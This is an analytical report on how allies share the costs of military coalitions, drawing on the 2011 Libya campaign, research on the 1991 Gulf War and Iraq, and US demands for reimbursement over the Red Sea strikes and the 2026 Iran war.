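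The dispute depends partly on whether one counts incremental or total cost. The incremental cost to the United States was low, and Britain, France and probably Denmark paid more per head. The United States bore much more of the total cost, because its taxpayers had bought and maintained the tankers and drones that no other country had in sufficient numbers. Gates was talking about total cost, but his 75 per cent figure included American forces in Asia and the Middle East, so it overstates what the United States was spending to defend Europe, let alone to protect Libyans.

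NATO's air commander, Ralph Jodice, was less critical of the countries that took part, saying they had given "everything they could," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Until Then*. In the magazine's *NATO's Lessons From Libya* (2013), he said that NATO's supreme commander had pressed governments for more, but "there wasn't more to be had." Jodice also thought it unrealistic to expect small countries to store months' worth of guided bombs. After the war, NATO discussed a rule that no member should have to supply more than half of any one capability. Because the United States had provided nearly 70 per cent of the refuelling capacity, the Europeans would have had to buy many more tankers to meet the rule. By 2013 they had not agreed to it.

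### Obama's defence of a limited role

President Barack Obama emphasized how much the allies were doing, while Gates complained that they did too little. In a speech on 28 March, Obama said that American leadership meant getting other countries to bear their share of the burden and pay their share of the costs. Five days after Gates's speech, the Obama administration (2011) sent the Speaker of the House a report on Libya, with a covering letter saying that the United States had built a coalition, stopped an advancing army and prevented a massacre, and now "supports NATO military operations."

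The administration had a legal reason to emphasise how little it was doing. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them, and that limit had passed in May. In the report, the administration argued that American forces were no longer engaged in "hostilities" under the law, since they were mostly supporting others and faced little danger. This argument was strained, because American drones were still firing missiles. It also gave the White House a reason to leave the bombing to the allies, regardless of its views on fair shares.

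In a 2016 interview with The Atlantic, Obama said that "free riders aggravate me" and that he had insisted that the Europeans and Arabs take the lead in Libya so that they could not stand by while Americans did all the fighting. This approach worked better than Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict for a large power that wanted the same result as its allies. France and Britain had pushed for the war, which made it credible that Washington would do less. But Obama admitted that he had put too much faith in the Europeans to follow up after Qaddafi fell.

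### Germany stays out

Germany had a seat on the Security Council in March 2011 and abstained on the resolution that authorised force, alongside Russia, China, India and Brazil. It then withdrew its ships from NATO's Mediterranean operations and its crew members from the AWACS aircraft that would fly near Libya. On 25 March the German parliament approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which let other countries' crews move to the Libya campaign without Germany joining the war.

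Germany's abstention from the campaign was only partial. German officers stayed in the NATO headquarters that ran it, and in June the defence ministry agreed to supply parts for guided bombs. Germany also kept paying its share of NATO's common funds.

Gates's explanation that many allies could not fight does not fit Germany. Germany had no constitutional reason to refuse after 1994, and it had used Tornados against air defences over Kosovo in 1999. Its government thought the Libya intervention risky and did not want to take part.

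Germany gave about DM 18 billion for the 1991 war but did not fight in it. In 2011 it was much freer to fight, yet it neither fought nor made a large payment. Its allies did not ask for one, and they had no fund for it to pay into. Under NATO's rule, a member that sends no aircraft pays almost nothing, so abstaining had become far cheaper.

### Qatar, the Emirates and Jordan

Arab governments helped the coalition most before the bombing began. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Security Council for a no-fly zone. Washington had been reluctant to start another war in a Muslim country without Arab support, and the request made it harder for Russia and China to use their vetoes. Five years later, the British Foreign Office still cited the request to defend the war.

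Three Arab states then sent aircraft:

- **Qatar** sent six Mirage fighters, which began patrolling with French aircraft in late March, and two transport aircraft.
- **The United Arab Emirates** sent six F-16s and six Mirages.
- **Jordan** sent six fighters, mainly to support and escort relief flights.

These were substantial forces for small countries, but letting them bomb was awkward. France and Qatar pressed Jodice to put Qatari Mirages on a bombing mission, although the Qatari pilots had not trained for it. "This is not a test range," Jodice objected. He eventually agreed because three of the four jets would be French and experienced pilots would fly them.

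Qatar contributed much more on the ground. It sold oil for the rebels, supplied them with fuel and money, and sent trainers. Libyan officials later estimated that it had delivered more than 20,000 tons of weapons. After Qaddafi's death, Qatar's chief of staff said that it had deployed hundreds of troops, with some in every region. The Emirates also armed and advised rebels. AIN reported that France and Britain had done similar work with the rebels, and NATO acknowledged that some allies had sent special forces under national command. NATO did not control this help, although its air campaign depended on the rebels' advance.

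The weapons and training probably shortened the war, since rebels from the western mountains, with foreign advisers, led the advance on Tripoli in August. But Qatar sent much of its aid directly to particular commanders, several of them Islamists, rather than through the rebels' National Transitional Council. The Emirates favoured some of those commanders' rivals. A militia with its own foreign supplier had less reason to obey the new government or give up its guns. Libya was already divided, and looted army depots would have armed the militias anyway, but the donors made it harder to build a national army. When Libya's factions went to war again in 2014, Qatar and the Emirates supported opposite sides.

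A coalition leader that welcomes contributions outside its command has little control over their purpose. Qatar was a model partner by Gates's standard because it took on costs and risks that most NATO members had avoided.

### The job nobody took

NATO ended its operation on 31 October 2011, although the head of the Transitional Council had asked it to stay until the end of the year. It left behind a weak interim government, hundreds of armed groups and large stocks of unguarded weapons. The United Nations had set up a political mission to advise the new authorities, but no country sent a force to protect them or disarm the militias.

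The Security Council's resolution had ruled out an occupying force, and Libya's new leaders did not want foreign soldiers. After Iraq and Afghanistan, the governments that had bombed Libya did not want to send them either. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller said at a 2013 symposium that letting the opposition take power "allowed NATO to walk away from responsibility" for Libya, and that avoiding that responsibility probably made the campaign politically feasible. His colleague Christopher Chivvis said that helping such a divided coalition to victory had led to Libya's fractured security. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Libya Model for Syria?*, he thought the allies would have to "seize the golden moment" just after a victory if they wanted to repeat the model.

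Britain's later spending suggests that stabilising and rebuilding Libya was a low priority. In *Libya*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Ellwood (2017) lists about £62 million from three government funds for this work since 2011. That is less than the £67 million Britain needed to replace the munitions it had used in seven months. The list may not include all British humanitarian aid.

In a September 2016 report on the intervention, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the government had "failed to identify that the threat to civilians was overstated" and had taken some of Qaddafi's rhetoric at face value. The committee noted that his troops had retaken other towns without massacring civilians. It said that by the summer of 2011 a limited mission to protect people had drifted into a policy of regime change, with no strategy for what would follow. It blamed the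 collapse of the state, the spread of weapons and the growth of the Islamic State group in Libya partly on the lack of a strategy, for which it held Cameron ultimately responsible.

Cameron had told members of parliament that January that Qaddafi was "bearing down on people in Benghazi." He declined to give evidence to the committee (MaltaToday's *UK MPs place blame on Cameron's Libya intervention for country’s ‘collapse’*). The Foreign Office said that the decision had been international and had the support of the Arab League and the Security Council. In its formal reply in November, the government said that the action had undoubtedly saved lives and that it was "entirely appropriate" to attack military sites once Qaddafi had ignored demands for a ceasefire (Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*). But it accepted many of the committee's recommendations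 about Libya after Qaddafi (Wired-Gov's *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions*, 2016). The committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, replied that ministers had not understood what the intervention would lead to.

Others disputed how the committee had reached its conclusions. H. A. Hellyer, a scholar of Arab politics, called its report commendable but "critically flawed" in The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK’s Libya report* (2016). Lord Richards, who had led Britain's armed forces during the war, told the committee that military planners had included a stabilisation phase for the aftermath, but that "implementing the plan was the problem" (UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*).

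The committee's argument about the threat to Benghazi is harder to judge. Qaddafi's restraint in other towns is evidence for it, but he had threatened Benghazi specifically, and governments had only a few days to decide. If the committee was right, Germany's abstention looks more like good judgement than free-riding. The criticism of what happened after the war is stronger, because it holds whether or not the intervention was justified. Lord Richards's defence supports this criticism, since a plan is of little use if no government will carry it out.

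### Libya and the Gulf War compared

| | Gulf War, 1991 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | $61.1 billion for the United States alone | about $2 billion for the United States, France, Britain and Canada |
| Who paid | Other governments covered 88% of the American cost | Each participant paid for itself |
| Coalition deaths in combat | over 200 | none |
| Who fought on the ground | mainly foreign armies | mainly Libyan rebels |
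| Afterwards | Kuwait's government returned, and Iraq had to pay compensation | No state took charge of security |

The low cost largely explains why nobody set up a fund. The Pentagon was spending about $300 million a day in Afghanistan, so the Libya campaign up to July cost it about as much as three days of that war. No leader would spend months extracting pledges for such a sum. Qatar and the Emirates, the two states in the region with the most money to spare, had also joined the war and used their money to gain influence among the rebels.

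The coalition faced little risk because Libyans took most of it. A later Libyan government count put the number of rebels killed at about 4,700. The American and European governments usually left the rebels out when they argued about who was fighting.

After the 1991 war, Kuwait could take charge of its own recovery because it had a government in exile that could return and enough oil wealth to rebuild the country. In Libya, the coalition destroyed the only government, and its members never agreed in advance who would help the next one. Asking for that agreement in March 2011 might have produced a better aftermath, or it might have left France and Britain with too few partners to start the operation.

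## What research finds about why states pay, fight or stay out

Germany gave billions for the 1991 Gulf War without fighting in it, bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 and stayed out of Libya in 2011. Political scientists have looked for general reasons behind such choices. The most useful study of the Gulf War, Bennett, Lepgold and Unger's *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (1994), traced how six governments decided what to contribute and compared their decisions with the predictions of rival theories.

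### Rival explanations for the Gulf War

Collective action theory, which comes from Olson and Zeckhauser, predicts that the leading state will carry most of the burden while smaller partners free-ride.

A second theory, from the political scientist Stephen Walt, is that states respond to threats, which depend on an adversary's power, distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. By this theory, the states that Iraq endangered most should have contributed most.

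Dependence on an ally can also matter. Glenn Snyder argued that every ally fears both abandonment (losing its protector) and entrapment (being dragged into the protector's wars). The more a state relies on its protector, the more it fears abandonment and the more likely it is to give what the protector asks for.

Leaders have to deal with voters, parliament and rival ministries. Those with public support, or enough power to ignore the public, should find it easier to send troops.

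A rough application of the first three theories to the six countries looks like this:

| Country | Collective action predicts | Threat predicts | Dependence on Washington predicts | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a large share | some effort | nothing, since it led | two-thirds of the troops |
| Britain | little | little | a contribution | 45,400 troops |
| France | little | little | little | 14,600 troops |
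| Egypt | little | a contribution | a contribution | 33,600 troops |
| Germany | little | little | a contribution | money |
| Japan | little | little | a contribution | money |

Collective action theory correctly predicts the role of the United States but not that of the other five states, which all contributed even though they could have left the job to Washington. Even for the United States, the prediction holds only for forces, since other governments covered most of the added cost.

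Threat helps to explain Egypt's participation in the Gulf War coalition. Bennett and colleagues point out that teaching Iraq not to attack its neighbours benefited Egypt more than distant countries, so it was a public good mainly within the region. But Egypt also depended on American aid, so the effects of threat and dependence cannot be separated in its case.

Of the theories in the study, dependence explains contributions best overall. Dependent allies made sizeable contributions even when the other theories predicted small ones. France fits this explanation poorly because it had its own nuclear weapons and kept its forces outside NATO's military command. One official said some in France worried that an American success would "leave no room for us to operate there," so preserving that room was a private benefit of taking part.

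Domestic politics mostly explains the form of the contributions. Leaders who depended on Washington but faced an unwilling public gave money instead of troops, as in Japan and Germany. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had more freedom. Few Egyptians objected to defending Saudi Arabia, but many disliked the idea of fighting fellow Arabs alongside Western armies. Mubarak sent troops anyway and dismissed their commander for being too soft on Iraq in public.

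In the model built from these results, outside pressure gives leaders a reason to contribute, and domestic politics determines what they can give. There was also some evidence, though thin, that ministries had bargained over the decisions.

### How much the Japanese case proves

Japan is the best single piece of evidence for the dependence explanation. It promised about $13 billion, although the threat and collective action explanations both predicted a small contribution, since Japan was far from Iraq and could have expected others to protect the oil supply.

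The study gives Japan's payment limited weight as evidence for the dependence theory. A theory gains most support when it makes only a weak prediction, its rivals strongly predict the opposite, and it still turns out to be right. Japan relied so heavily on American protection that the dependence theory strongly predicted it would pay. A refusal would have seriously damaged the theory, but the payment does less to confirm it. The study found no truly decisive case among the six.

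A bigger problem is that the six countries studied did not include Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which gave Washington more than Japan did. Threat easily explains their contributions, so a study that included them would probably have given threat more weight. Jordan stayed out despite its reliance on Saudi oil and Western aid, which suggests that dependence can fail to produce a contribution when public opposition is strong enough. The study's model allows for this, but its sample could not show it because all six countries contributed something.

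Some of the measurements favour the American point of view. The study judged diplomatic support by whether a government backed US policy, because governments could have pursued the UN's goals in several ways. A French peace proposal would therefore count against France even if it was a sincere attempt to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The study acknowledged that this approach might seem "excessively U.S.-centered." It also left out leaders' beliefs, because insiders' accounts of such a recent and politicised event were hard to get.

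### Was secure oil worth the price?

The argument about Japan depends on Japan having had little at stake in the Gulf itself. Many Americans thought it had a lot at stake, because it imported so much oil from the region. The Senate Budget Committee compared countries' dependence on Gulf oil with the number of people they had sent, which made the United States look badly overburdened.

The economists Terasawa and Gates (1993) concluded in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf* that Germany and Japan had paid more than their benefits justified. Hinkley (1991), in *Costs of Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, explains their reasoning, drawing on an earlier version of the paper. Hinkley was a naval officer whose thesis they supervised, so this account is not independent support for their argument.

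Oil sells on a world market, so if Gulf supplies fall, the price rises for every buyer, including one that gets its oil from Texas. How much a country benefits from preventing this therefore depends on how much its income would fall when the price goes up, wherever its oil comes from.

In their simulation, an exporter loses half its oil and the world price rises by 15 per cent. A country that imports all its oil loses 3 per cent of its GNP, while one that imports half loses 5 per cent. This result depends heavily on how the two economies use oil. A 1 per cent cut in the oil available to industry lowers industrial output by 0.6 per cent in the half-importer and 0.2 per cent in the full importer. The simulation shows that the Senate's measure could be wrong, because a country that imports more oil can lose less, but it doesn't establish that the United States gained more than Japan. Hinkley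 also cites International Monetary Fund estimates for a 50 per cent price rise, in which industrial countries' losses did not follow their dependence on Gulf oil either.

They also argue that Iraq could not have kept the price of oil high for long. Consumers would have used less oil or switched fuels, and other producers would have pumped more. Oil cost $15 to $17 a barrel before the crisis and as much as $32 during it. The embargo removed Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil from the market and encouraged speculation, so resisting Iraq may have raised the price more in the short run than leaving Iraq alone would have.

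This is a good objection to Abelson and Allison's Los Angeles Times estimate of how much money the troops were saving Japan, but a "temporary" price rise could still last years. After the 1979 shock, oil prices did not collapse until 1986. At Abelson and Allison's rate of $7 billion a year for each extra dollar per barrel, a $10 rise would cost importing countries $70 billion if it lasted one year and $420 billion if it lasted six. The dispute over whether Japan paid too much is largely about how long high prices would have lasted, and the war prevented anyone from finding out.

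The case for dependence is stronger if Terasawa and Gates are right, because oil then cannot explain what Japan paid, and fear of damaging its relations with Washington becomes the best remaining explanation. If they are wrong, Japan had a large stake in the outcome, and its payment is easier to explain.

Hinkley doubted that anyone could calculate fair shares, partly because oil was only one benefit, along with the independence of small states and a more stable region. He found that Saudi Arabia's net contribution was modest after subtracting its extra oil revenue from everything it gave, including aid to other countries. The net figure could have been negative if raising oil production had cost the Saudis less than the $4 billion they claimed. He recommended working on a fair process instead of a formula, and thought that allies asked for large sums in future should have more say in the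 policy.

### Combinations of reasons in Libya

Bennett and colleagues examined six countries closely. Haesebrouck (2017), in *NATO Burden Sharing in Libya*, used qualitative comparative analysis to study the pattern of contributions across the alliance. This method suits questions where several reasons may matter together and different countries may reach the same decision for different reasons.

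Suppose a researcher records whether each country felt threatened, whether it depended on the United States, and whether its government was on the left. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible combinations. The researcher groups the countries by combination and checks which groups contributed heavily. If threatened, dependent countries contributed heavily under both left-wing and right-wing governments, party made no difference for those countries and can be left out of the explanation for them. Countries in a different situation might contribute heavily only under left-wing governments. The result is a short list of combinations that go with high contributions, and a separate analysis can produce a similar list for low contributions. Some versions of the method use scores between 0 and 1, so a country can count as partly threatened.

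Haesebrouck combined explanations based on collective action, threat, alliance politics and domestic constraints. In the combinations he found, a government's party mattered together with the benefits its country wanted from taking part, and neither was enough alone. Left-wing parties were more inclined than right-wing ones to support the campaign, although the right is usually expected to be readier to use force. A plausible reason is that governments presented the war as a way to protect civilians, which may have appealed more to the left.

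The governing party alone cannot explain which countries bombed Libya in 2011. Britain, Canada, Denmark, France and Italy all had centre-right prime ministers or presidents that March, but Norway, which bombed heavily, as Denmark did, had a Labour prime minister. The right also governed many countries that stayed out of the fighting, including Germany, Poland and Hungary.

The method has too few cases for its five yes-or-no conditions, and more careful coding cannot fix this. The conditions produce 32 possible combinations, but NATO had only 28 members in 2011, so some combinations must be empty and others may contain only one or two countries. Moving the line between a "high" and a "low" contribution could change the result, for instance by reclassifying the Netherlands, whose F-16s dropped no bombs.

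More than sixty partners joined the American-led coalition against the Islamic State group, but only a handful carried out air strikes. A later study, Haesebrouck's *Democratic Participation in the Air Strikes Against Islamic State*, again attributes the pattern to a combination of alliance politics, perceived threat and domestic institutions, which offers some support for the general approach. The chapter *Qualitative comparative analysis* lists similar work on the 2003 Iraq war and on junior partners in coalitions. A single-cause theory is hard to defend when studies of several wars find that causes interact, but the combinations found in Libya may not apply to the next operation.

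### Did Washington buy its partners in 2003?

Critics of the Iraq war said that the United States had bribed or bullied its partners into joining. *Coalition of the bribed and bullied?* (Newnham 2008) collected examples of aid, access to American markets and threats of sanctions, and found that such tactics were "often effective." Examples can show that Washington made offers and threats, but they are weaker evidence that these changed a government's mind, since some of the governments might have joined anyway.

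*Buying Friends?* (Riegler, Lis and Hisarciklilar, 2017) tested the idea statistically, using data on 115 countries from 2003 to 2009, 30 of which had sent troops to Iraq. It estimated how the likelihood of sending troops varied with trade, American investment and American aid, each measured against the size of the country's economy. The model included both the level of each in 2001, before preparations for the war, and the change since then. The paper used the change as a proxy for what a government had expected to gain. This works only if Washington kept its promises, which the paper called a strong assumption.

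Countries that traded more with the United States, or whose trade with it grew, were more likely to join. Investment and military aid made no clear difference. Countries whose economic aid rose were, if anything, less likely to send troops, perhaps because many large recipients were African states that stayed out.

The result for trade is fragile. When the test was repeated for six overlapping periods, growth in trade was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in two of them, and the level of trade before the war was significant in one. The political results were clearer. Former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, were much more likely to join, as were countries already serving in Afghanistan. Former Pact members made up 15 of the 39 countries with troops in Iraq. Riegler and colleagues think many of them wanted protection from Russia, which again points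 to dependence.

The finding on aid is weaker than it looks. The data left out nine members of the coalition, including Georgia, whose deployment Washington had subsidised. The model also gave Britain's 46,000 troops and Kazakhstan's tiny contingent equal weight. And because the study covered only aid that was actually paid, it can't show how much Washington was willing to pay, or for whose participation. It missed, for example, a package worth billions that Turkey turned down.

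Other studies also find little sign that states generally exchange aid for troops. According to Riegler and colleagues, Srdjan Vucetic's study of coalitions between 1950 and 2001 found that trade had a limited effect and aid had none. Atsushi Tago's 2008 article compared American aid to countries that joined coalitions with aid to those that did not, and Henke lists it among works suggesting that such payments are sporadic and rarely decisive. But she also lists Newnham's article there, although its own conclusion is more favourable to payments.

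These results are compatible with the deals Henke found in the archives. A leader might pay a few important partners a great deal without raising average aid to coalition members. Side payments in other forms, such as debt relief, may not appear in the aid figures.

Some researchers have tried to predict when states will pay. Lanoszka (2011) argues in *Paying for Multilateralism* that an American president pays more for partners when the other party controls Congress, because foreign support helps show that an operation does not serve narrow interests. The argument fits the cancellation of Egypt's debt in 1990, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress. It fits the offer to Turkey less well, since Republicans controlled both houses of Congress by early 2003. Ohtsuki proposes that donors get more effort from democracies, whose leaders find it harder to divert the money to political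 favours at home.

Countries that receive more military aid may even cooperate less. *Bang for the Buck?* compared American military aid with recipients' behaviour towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. With limited exceptions, more aid led to significantly less cooperation, which the study calls "reverse leverage." One possible explanation is that governments can take American money and still refuse American requests when they know the United States needs them. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) treats the negative relationship as still unexplained, and proposes a new explanation in which counterterrorism aid is a form of insurance. Both papers study security cooperation in general, so they don't show that paying for a particular deployment fails.

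### What holds across NATO

Research on NATO as a whole supports a similar distinction between why states contribute and whether they are able to. Collective action theory explains why the largest member tends to contribute the most, but it doesn't explain much about why shares change or why two small members behave differently. Threat and dependence explain more of the members' motives. Explaining a particular decision usually requires looking at domestic politics.

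The weight of each factor varies between operations. In a 2004 study of five NATO members in the Kosovo war, David Auerswald found that stronger states were more willing to contribute, which partly fits collective action theory. Threat explained little, although it had helped to explain contributions to the Gulf War. There is also evidence from outside wartime that dependence on allies matters. Jens Ringsmose examined three Cold War decisions about the size of Denmark's armed forces and found that the government worried more about its allies' demands than about the Soviet Union.

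Recent work mostly refines this picture. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argued in January 2025 that allies hold back partly because they see different threats, often for geographic reasons. West Germany, which bordered the Warsaw Pact, was readier to invest in defence than much of Western Europe. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* agrees that dependent allies are open to pressure but adds that a protector may not want to press them, because allies that can defend themselves have less reason to follow its lead. If so, a small contribution does not always mean an ally resisted pressure, since the leader may not have pressed hard.

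Scherbarth, in a master's thesis on support for Ukraine, criticises earlier research for treating each country's behaviour as fixed. The criticism also applies to both wars discussed here. Japan raised its offer repeatedly in 1990 and 1991. In the Libya operation, Italy began bombing late and Norway left early. Researchers who give each country a single score miss the pressure, fatigue or change of mind that a theory should explain.

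### What the data leave out

Most research on NATO's burdens concerns defence budgets, which governments publish every year in comparable form. Few studies examine why a state sends one kind of force instead of another, although this choice often determines how much danger its soldiers face. Davidson (2021) improves on budget-based research by comparing the main American allies in Afghanistan and Iraq by troops relative to population, deaths relative to the number deployed, military spending, and aid to the two countries. He kept these measures separate, so he did not have to decide how to weigh money against deaths, but the comparison produces no overall ranking.

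The cases are few and not independent. The United States led or was the indispensable partner in nearly all of them, and the same European countries appear repeatedly. The pattern of dependence on the leader may therefore be mainly a feature of American alliances rather than a general rule. A coalition under another leader, or one whose members did not need the leader's protection, could behave quite differently.

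Pressure also makes contributions hard to interpret. If Japan paid because it feared American anger, the $13 billion reflects Washington's bargaining power at least as much as Japan's interest in Kuwait. The same payment can count as evidence of willingness, dependence or fear of blame. Better tests would record each country's stake and dependence before the leader asks for anything, and would include countries that later refuse. *Operational and Industrial Burden Sharing/Burden Sharing in Practice*, from DSCU, the Pentagon's training institution for security cooperation, describes a related problem: officials accept that they must understand their partners, but it is still unclear which characteristics they should look at.

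## Demands for repayment after the event: the Red Sea and the Iran war

In 1990, American officials secured their first pledges of money four months before the bombing of Iraq began. In President Donald Trump's second term, officials have twice decided to use force before discussing who else should pay.

### The Red Sea, March 2025

In March 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Senior officials had discussed the strikes in a group chat on the messaging app Signal, and the messages leaked. According to Jewish Insider (2025), a participant called "SM", whom reporters took to be the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wrote that Trump had approved the strikes but that Washington should soon "make clear to Egypt and Europe what we expect in return." SM also wrote that officials still had to work out how to enforce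 this if Europe refused. Fortune (2025) reported that the officials thought Europe owed something because the ships carried more goods there than to the United States.

The officials had some basis for seeking payment, since a safe sea lane is a public good. But The New York Times pointed out that the European Union had made no official request for the strikes. Europeans may still have wanted them, because a free-rider also has good reason not to ask. The lack of a request nonetheless weakens the claim that they owed money, since they had never agreed to the operation or its cost. Marx (2025) also described an acknowledgement in Europe that the officials' scornful tone in the leak would further worsen relations with Washington.

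### Four demands over the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The most intense phase lasted about 40 days. A ceasefire followed but did not hold, and in July Trump announced new strikes and restored a naval blockade of Iran. By November he was calling the war "effectively over" militarily, but there was no agreement to end it.

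The White House first raised the question of payment on 30 March, a month into the war. A reporter asked whether Arab countries would help to pay, and the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that this was something Trump would be "quite interested in calling them to do" (Erickson, Jones and Psaledakis, *Trump interested in calling on Arab states to help pay*, 2026).

Trump made the demand himself in July, when he announced the new strikes. IANS's *Trump wants Gulf allies to pay for US security* (2026) reports that he wanted "to be reimbursed because we're protecting a very rich portion of the world." He named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait, and said the United States did not need the region's oil. He also backed away from a threat to charge tolls in the Strait, according to The Hitavada's *Trump wants Gulf allies to pay for US security* (2026). A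 toll would have avoided the free-rider problem by making ships pay for passage.

On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that countries which had been "no help to us whatsoever" should and would reimburse the United States when the war was over, but he did not name them. Yonhap's *Trump says 'no help' countries should reimburse US after Iran war ends* (2026) noted that South Korea was still considering whether to send forces to help secure the Strait. In April Trump had called South Korea "not helpful" and complained that American troops were stationed there "in harm's way," next to North Korea's nuclear weapons. It is reasonable to infer that Trump wanted ships from Seoul at least as much as money, and that he was using its dependence on American protection to get them. During the 1991 Gulf War South Korea had settled a similar demand with a modest sum and about 200 personnel.

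Trump made the broadest demand in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, five days after his party lost the midterm elections. He said that the countries the United States had protected would repay "any and all costs." For the first time he included Israel, which he said would not exist without American help.

These demands rest on different principles. In July and November, states were asked to pay because the United States had protected them, while in September they were asked to pay because they had not helped. The five Gulf monarchies had provided bases, so by the September standard they should have owed nothing. Trump had praised their "bravery" in March. Israel had fought alongside the United States from the first day.

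By 20 November no government had announced a payment or an agreement to pay. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a British think tank, called Trump's comments "political signalling rather than a serious policy proposal" in Dominican Republic Post's *Trump says Israel, Gulf allies must repay Iran war cost* (2026), an explainer first published by Al Jazeera. Bader al-Saif, a historian at Kuwait University, thought the November statement was meant for Americans and that most Gulf governments would see it that way. The election makes this plausible, but Trump had been interested in the idea since March, so it cannot have been only a reaction to losing.

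Because Israel receives American aid, it is the only country from which Washington could recover money without consent. On election day Trump said the United States would stop sending Israel roughly $4 billion in funding by the end of 2026. *Trump Says Nations Should Pay US For Iran War* (Cook, 2026) puts current military aid at about $3.8 billion a year, under an agreement that runs until 2028. Two years without aid would save about $7.6 billion, less than a sixth of the war's cost so far. The cut could serve as repayment, but this is only an inference. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had already said he wanted to end the aid over about ten years.

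### What the war has cost

| Estimate | Period covered | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testimony | to spring | about 25 |
| White House budget director | to 30 June | about 30 |
| Pentagon inspector general, including the State Department | to 29 June | 33.4 |
| Defence secretary | to July | 37.5 |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | to 1 August | 38 |
| Pentagon | to mid-October | 47.1 |
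| Pentagon | to 13 November | 48.3 |

The first figure was disputed from the start. CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion* reported that officials familiar with internal assessments thought the real cost was about twice as high, partly because the Pentagon had not fully counted damaged equipment and bases. The budget director's figure comes from Park (2026), *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, and the next three come from Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026). The October figure comes from the Al Jazeera explainer, and the latest from Israel National News' *Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (2026).

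Most of the money is for replacing weapons. *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026) breaks down the October estimate into more than $29 billion for munitions and more than $6 billion for lost equipment, including many drones. That leaves at most $12 billion for everything else. CBO expected each further month to cost $2 billion if violence stayed low, $3 billion if it increased, and possibly more if the fighting escalated further. The Pentagon's estimates rose faster, by $9.6 billion in the roughly three months to mid-October, though some of the rise may reflect earlier losses that officials had only just counted. In November the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, confirmed that the blockade alone cost about $32.5 million a day, or nearly $1 billion a month.

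Air defence was among the biggest expenses. CBO counted more than $13 billion of interceptor missiles used by the United States up to the start of August, about a third of its whole estimate. Cook cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces had fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors and over 200 of the larger THAAD missiles by mid-July. At roughly $4 million each, the Patriots cost about $6.8 billion. CBO also thought that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its interceptors since June 2025, when it first struck Iran, and that rebuilding the stock would take at least five years. The price of the missiles leaves out the risk of running short in another war during that time.

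CBO's estimate covers incremental cost, so it excludes the forces' basic operating costs, which the budget already covered. But it is narrower than GAO's incremental cost figure for the 1991 war, which included future benefits for veterans. CBO left out the costs of deaths and injuries, veterans' health care and disability payments, later equipment maintenance, diplomacy, foreign aid and spending by other departments. It also relied largely on public reports because the Pentagon did not answer its questions.

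The biggest omission is probably the damage to American bases, which the inspector general's estimate and the Pentagon's latest one also leave out. The inspector general counted "hundreds" of damaged or destroyed American buildings and structures in eight countries. At a Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren cited an estimate of at least $400 million for the navy's headquarters in Bahrain alone. Cao said he could not give a full assessment because his people could not safely go there. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, included base damage and put the Pentagon's added costs at about $40 billion, within a range of $34 billion to $42 billion. It was written after the ceasefire and does not cover the later fighting.

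The final bill for the bases depends on how many of them Washington rebuilds and how much the host countries contribute. Repairs may be the easiest cost for Gulf governments to cover, since the buildings are on their territory and the governments could provide the work in kind. This is an inference from the 1991 war, when Saudi Arabia supplied buildings, fuel and water. No Gulf government has announced such an offer.

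For now, American taxpayers are paying. The Pentagon covered the operating costs by taking money from training and maintenance. The White House then asked Congress for $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. Park calculated that only about a third of the total was for the war. The Congressional Budget Office found that nearly 37 per cent of the request was not directly related to the war, which implies that the war's share was larger than Park calculated. Democrats objected that the request also covered National Guard deployments in American cities.

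None of these estimates includes the effect of higher energy prices on consumers. According to CBO, these caused more than 40 per cent of American consumer inflation in the second quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that CBO expects inflation in early 2027 to be half a percentage point higher than it had forecast before the war. Other oil importers also face higher prices, so some of the countries that Trump accuses of not helping have been paying for the war in this way.

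Dividing the cost among countries would be harder than calculating the total. Cook notes that it is difficult to tell how many interceptors defended each state. An American battery in Bahrain protects both the navy's headquarters and nearby residents. The extra fuel for American aircraft cannot sensibly be charged to any one country.

### The Gulf states' side

The Gulf states say that Washington did not inform them of its plans to attack Iran, according to the Al Jazeera explainer. *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different complaint, that the notice was inadequate and that the United States ignored their warnings about what a war would do to the region. In both accounts, the Gulf states had no part in the decision.

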